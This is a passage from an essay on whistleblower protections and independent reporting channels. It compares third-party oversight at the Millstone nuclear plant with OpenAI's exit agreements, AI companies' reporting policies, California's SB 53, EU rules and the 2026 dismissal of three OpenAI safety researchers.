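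The order gave the outsiders unusually strong protection:

- None of them could have worked on the activities they would oversee.
- They had unrestricted access to the site and could investigate alleged harassment themselves.
- They reported to the NRC and the company at the same time, at least every quarter, so the company could not edit their findings first.
- The company had to answer every recommendation.
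- If an employee would not take a concern to either the company or the NRC, the outsiders had to accept it and pass it to the NRC.

The company chose Little Harbor Consultants, whose team had run and audited similar programmes. The NRC interviewed the team by telephone and required the company and Little Harbor to certify under oath that the consultants were financially independent. The contract also barred Little Harbor from working for the plant's parent company for 12 months after the order ended, which gave the consultants less reason to report favourably in the hope of future work.

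*Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (Callan, 1998), by the NRC's senior staff official, reports that the plant had three or four people working full-time on employees' concerns before the order and about 25 by April 1998. A panel of employees from different parts of the plant monitored the programme and reported to the head of the nuclear business.

None of this prevented retaliation. In the summer of 1997, with Little Harbor already on site, two contract workers lost their jobs after questioning a manual for motor-operated valves. The company, the consultants and the NRC each investigated and concluded that the workers had been dismissed after raising concerns, as the NRC (1999) reported when it proposed an $88,000 fine. The company reversed its decision and created an Executive Review Board, a group of managers who had to review reprimands, demotions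 and dismissals before they took effect. The board checked for signs of retaliation and considered whether the decision might discourage other employees from speaking up.

### Measuring whether people speak up

The company and its overseers could not rely on the number of complaints alone, because a rise might mean either more problems or more trust. The company set four criteria for restarting a reactor: employees were willing to raise concerns, managers resolved them, the special programme effectively handled those that managers did not resolve, and the company could find and fix departments where people were afraid to speak up.

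Little Harbor assessed these criteria using 12 features of a healthy safety culture, each graded on a five-step colour scale from red to green. The two lowest grades meant the plant was not ready. The consultants interviewed 239 workers from across the plant in mid-1997 and 298 in February 1998. They also read case files and watched the programme's staff at work. In one set of results, 88 per cent of the people contacted said they would use the programme again.

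The numbers of complaints were still useful when the NRC compared where people took them.

| Year | Concerns taken to the company | Of these, substantiated by April 1998 | Allegations taken to the NRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 96 | 53 | 71 |
| 1997 | 199 | 109 | 74 |

The number of concerns raised with the company doubled, while the number of allegations made to the NRC barely changed. The company's share of the total rose from 57 per cent to 73 per cent, although some people may have reported to both. About 55 per cent of the concerns raised with the company proved justified in each year, so the increase did not come only from unfounded reports. The NRC's 74 allegations were more than it received about any other nuclear site that year, and would have looked very bad without the company's figures.

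The company's count of "focus areas", or groups with serious problems between staff and managers, was a less reliable measure. It fell from 33 in mid-1997 to nine by March 1998, but the company had stopped listing groups whose problems it caught early. The NRC accepted the change but noted that the count might no longer be a useful indicator. Companies can drift in how they measure safety as well as in their safety standards.

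### How the oversight ended

The NRC allowed one reactor to restart in June 1998 but kept Little Harbor in place to see whether the improvements would last once the plant was earning money again. In January 1999, *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company* (Travers, 1999) recommended ending the order. Travers, who had succeeded Callan, cited seven months of steady performance and falling allegations but conceded that there was "still some fragility" in the programmes.

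The NRC (1999) lifted the order on 11 March, almost two and a half years after issuing it. It had proposed the fine over the valve workers only two days earlier, but the dismissals dated from 1997 and the company had since corrected them.

A more serious objection is that the company wanted to keep hiring Little Harbor for periodic reviews, which meant changing the contract clause that barred future work. The NRC's staff did not object. They thought the consultants had been suitably critical, and local residents wanted them to stay. But the clause was meant to remove the hope of future business, and it was less effective if the parties could drop it as soon as the final assessment was favourable.

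The regulator also had weaknesses. In January 1999, its chairman ordered an independent review of 1996 dismissals at Millstone after the agency's inspector general questioned how staff had handled the complaints (NRC, *Independent Review of Millstone Firings Ordered*, 1999). The following month, the commissioners asked for faster processing of retaliation allegations (Vietti-Cook, *Staff Requirements*, 1999).

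The company's programme outlasted the order and a change of owner. In 2021 the chief nuclear officer of Dominion Energy, which by then owned Millstone, said the plant still had a way to report concerns outside the normal management chain, "as every nuclear plant has" (The Day's *Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2021)). An executive's assurance is weak evidence that the programme worked well.

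### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that the agreement also forbade them to disclose that it existed, and that people who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later described the test in India, refused. He said the equity he expected to lose was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

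Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision allowing it, and that he was embarrassed. Vox then reported that company documents bearing his signature gave OpenAI that power. He may have signed them without reading them closely. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from their promise not to criticize the company.

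The threat could have worked even if OpenAI never intended to carry it out, because people could only test it by risking the money. It also silenced former employees, who would otherwise have been relatively free to speak because they no longer had a job or promotion to lose. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had also illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators.

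In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

- not to prohibit criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away money people have earned;
- to provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
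- to let staff discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who reveal confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The last request is the most contentious. A company can reasonably fear that an employee will misjudge a danger and publish something useful to hackers or competitors. But if the company always decides whether its own process has failed, it can keep any concern private indefinitely. An independent recipient would make this conflict easier to resolve, because staff could take a concern outside the company without publishing it.

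### What companies promise their staff

In March 2024, OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, and that October it published its policy on raising concerns. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let staff anonymously report breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer. In the same document, Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop anyone from raising safety concerns.

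Reports about the chief executive are the hardest to handle. Anthropic's 2024 policy provided for reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer's own conduct to go to one or more directors. It did not mention a similar route for reports about the chief executive, although a separate internal procedure may have provided one. The officer is a co-founder who now makes release decisions jointly with the chief executive, so an employee might doubt that the officer would be neutral.

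Sending such a report to the board is not enough either, because the chief executive may sit on it. Sam Altman has been back on OpenAI's board since March 2024, and Dario Amodei sits on Anthropic's. A policy should name a director who does not work for the company to receive these reports, and let that director hire an investigator without asking management for money.

Public comparisons show little about how well these channels work. For its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked outside experts to grade seven companies in six areas, using 33 indicators drawn from public documents and a questionnaire. Anthropic received the highest grade (C+), followed by OpenAI (C) and Google DeepMind (C−). The *AI Safety Index* found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and had done so after the reports about its exit agreements.

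These grades covered everything from safety testing to information sharing, so Anthropic could come first without having published its whistleblowing policy. A published policy lets outsiders check who receives a report and what protection the company promises, but not whether staff believe the promise. Boeing's employees had a confidential portal, but many doubted that it would keep their identities secret. To compare AI companies properly, an outsider would have to interview their staff, as Little Harbor did at Millstone.

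### Dangers that break no law

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, but an AI company can do something dangerous without breaking any law, for instance by halving the time it gives testers. The *Right to Warn* letter made this one of its main arguments for new protections.

California's SB 53 partly closes the gap. Since January 2026 it has protected employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers reports of a violation of the act, or of a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if the danger breaks no law. Employees are protected when they report to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities, or people inside the company who have authority over them or the power to investigate or correct the problem.

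The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, which is much more than NASA offers. It must share reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but it need not share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses. The act does not specify who should investigate in that case.

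If an employee who sues shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the burden of proof shifts to the company. It must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons.

However, the protection is narrow and excludes most staff, such as an engineer who notices a problem but has no responsibility for these risks. It is also poorly suited to cases where safety standards slip gradually. An engineer who reported the first slight burn on a shuttle O-ring would have struggled to call it a specific and substantial danger, and by the time the danger was obvious, NASA had been accepting damage for years. A company also does not violate the act if it follows the proper process to weaken its safety framework, so the act may not protect an employee who objects to the change.

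The European Union's rules cover more people, including contractors, job applicants and former employees. The AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI rules, with protection starting on 2 August 2026. Under the directive, breaches include conduct that complies with a rule's wording but defeats its purpose, which could help someone reporting the use of a loophole. The directive also allows people to go directly to the authorities and, in some cases, such as imminent danger, to the public.

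The European Commission's AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can report anonymously in any official EU language, then use the tool to track their report and answer questions. The tool opened more than eight months before the directive's protection covered breaches of the AI Act, so early users had to rely more heavily on staying anonymous.

US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with sponsors from both parties. It would protect people who report security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law or failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI. Employees who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and twice their lost pay. The bill does not appear to have become law by December 2026, so protection still depends heavily on where an employee works.

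### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, which the newspaper did not name. OpenAI said its investigation had found that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI cited its policies on both accessing and handling information, so the alleged misconduct may have involved more than sharing information with outsiders.

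The researchers responded with an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. On 9 October OpenAI publicly defended the dismissals, calling the researchers' conduct a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company said they had violated clear policies and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not specify what they had done.

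Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of the way he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, but gave no further details. He said that talking to METR was his job.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

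These accounts contradict each other about motive, but less directly about what happened. Korbak could have had permission to talk to METR and still have told it something he was not supposed to share. Balesni could have removed the details he considered sensitive when OpenAI's policy required someone else to make that judgement. OpenAI could also have used a minor or ambiguous breach as an excuse to remove inconvenient staff. The three cases may differ too, since Korbak and Balesni described different work, although OpenAI gave one explanation for all of them.

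The public evidence doesn't settle the matter. It would help to know what the researchers shared, which rule they broke, whether a manager had approved the contact, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who did something similar. METR could say whether it received anything unexpected, though it may be bound by confidentiality. OpenAI may have legal or security reasons for withholding details about former employees. Without those details, though, outsiders have only OpenAI's word that the rules were clear.

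SB 53 would not clearly protect anything the researchers told METR, because its list of protected recipients does not include outside evaluators. A report of the same danger to the Attorney General or a suitable manager could have qualified for protection. This gap is awkward when companies cite outside evaluators as evidence of their openness. If staff may tell an evaluator only what managers approve, the evaluator depends on those managers much as NASA's engineers depended on Boeing for data about Starliner. But an evaluator investigating a cyberattack handles material that could help other attackers, so OpenAI needs rules about what staff can share.

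The researchers wrote in their letter that they feared the communications about their dismissals had weakened OpenAI's culture of speaking freely and disagreeing openly about safety. They knew that culture well, but they were in dispute with the company and no longer worked there. No published survey shows whether their former colleagues spoke up less afterward.

Such an effect does not depend on who was right, because employees who cannot tell which conversation led to three colleagues' dismissals may avoid all similar conversations, including permitted ones. Millstone's employee panel surveyed staff after prominent incidents to look for this effect. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could commission a similar survey and receive the results directly. It could also ask someone outside management to review the dismissals confidentially, and require such a review before OpenAI can next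 dismiss a safety researcher over contact with an evaluator.

### Three tests for a channel

A whistleblower channel is independent if the person who receives a report doesn't answer to the people the report is about. Its veto power depends on whether a report can stop anything during an investigation. Its staying power depends on who can close it or change its rules.

| Channel | Who receives the report | Can it trigger a halt? | Does it survive new management? |
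|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's reporting system | A contractor, then NASA's headquarters safety office | Not automatically | Yes, since 1987 |
| Millstone under the order | The company, the NRC or the consultants | Reactors stayed shut until the NRC was satisfied with the whole programme | The order ended in 1999, but the company's programme outlasted a change of owner |
| Anthropic's policy | The Responsible Scaling Officer | The officer can refuse to approve a model | The company can rewrite the policy |
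| SB 53's internal channel | The company, with quarterly reports to directors | No | Yes, unless the law changes |
| EU reporting tool | The AI Office | Not automatically, but the Commission can restrict a model | Yes, companies do not control it |

Millstone's channel had the most force because the company could not earn money from its reactors until the regulator was satisfied. No AI company is known to face a similar constraint. If an employee reports that a team skipped a required test, the company can still release the model while it investigates. SB 53's quarterly report to directors could arrive weeks after the release, too late to help a committee whose main power is to delay releases.

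Stopping a release for every complaint would be impractical. Even at Millstone, nearly half of the concerns taken to the company in 1996 and 1997 had not been substantiated by April 1998, and many of the concerns employees raised there had nothing to do with nuclear safety. A disgruntled employee could also use an automatic halt to harm the company. A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems. If a report alleged that a required test or safeguard was missing, the company would have to hold the release until someone outside the project had checked. That should usually take a day or two, because the checker would only need to find out whether the test results exist.

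The channel also needs protection from the managers it may embarrass. A company could require its safety committee's consent before changing the reporting policy, replacing the person who receives reports or cutting the investigation budget. The person who receives reports could send serious ones to management and, at the same time, to the safety committee at OpenAI or the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic, as Little Harbor did with the NRC.
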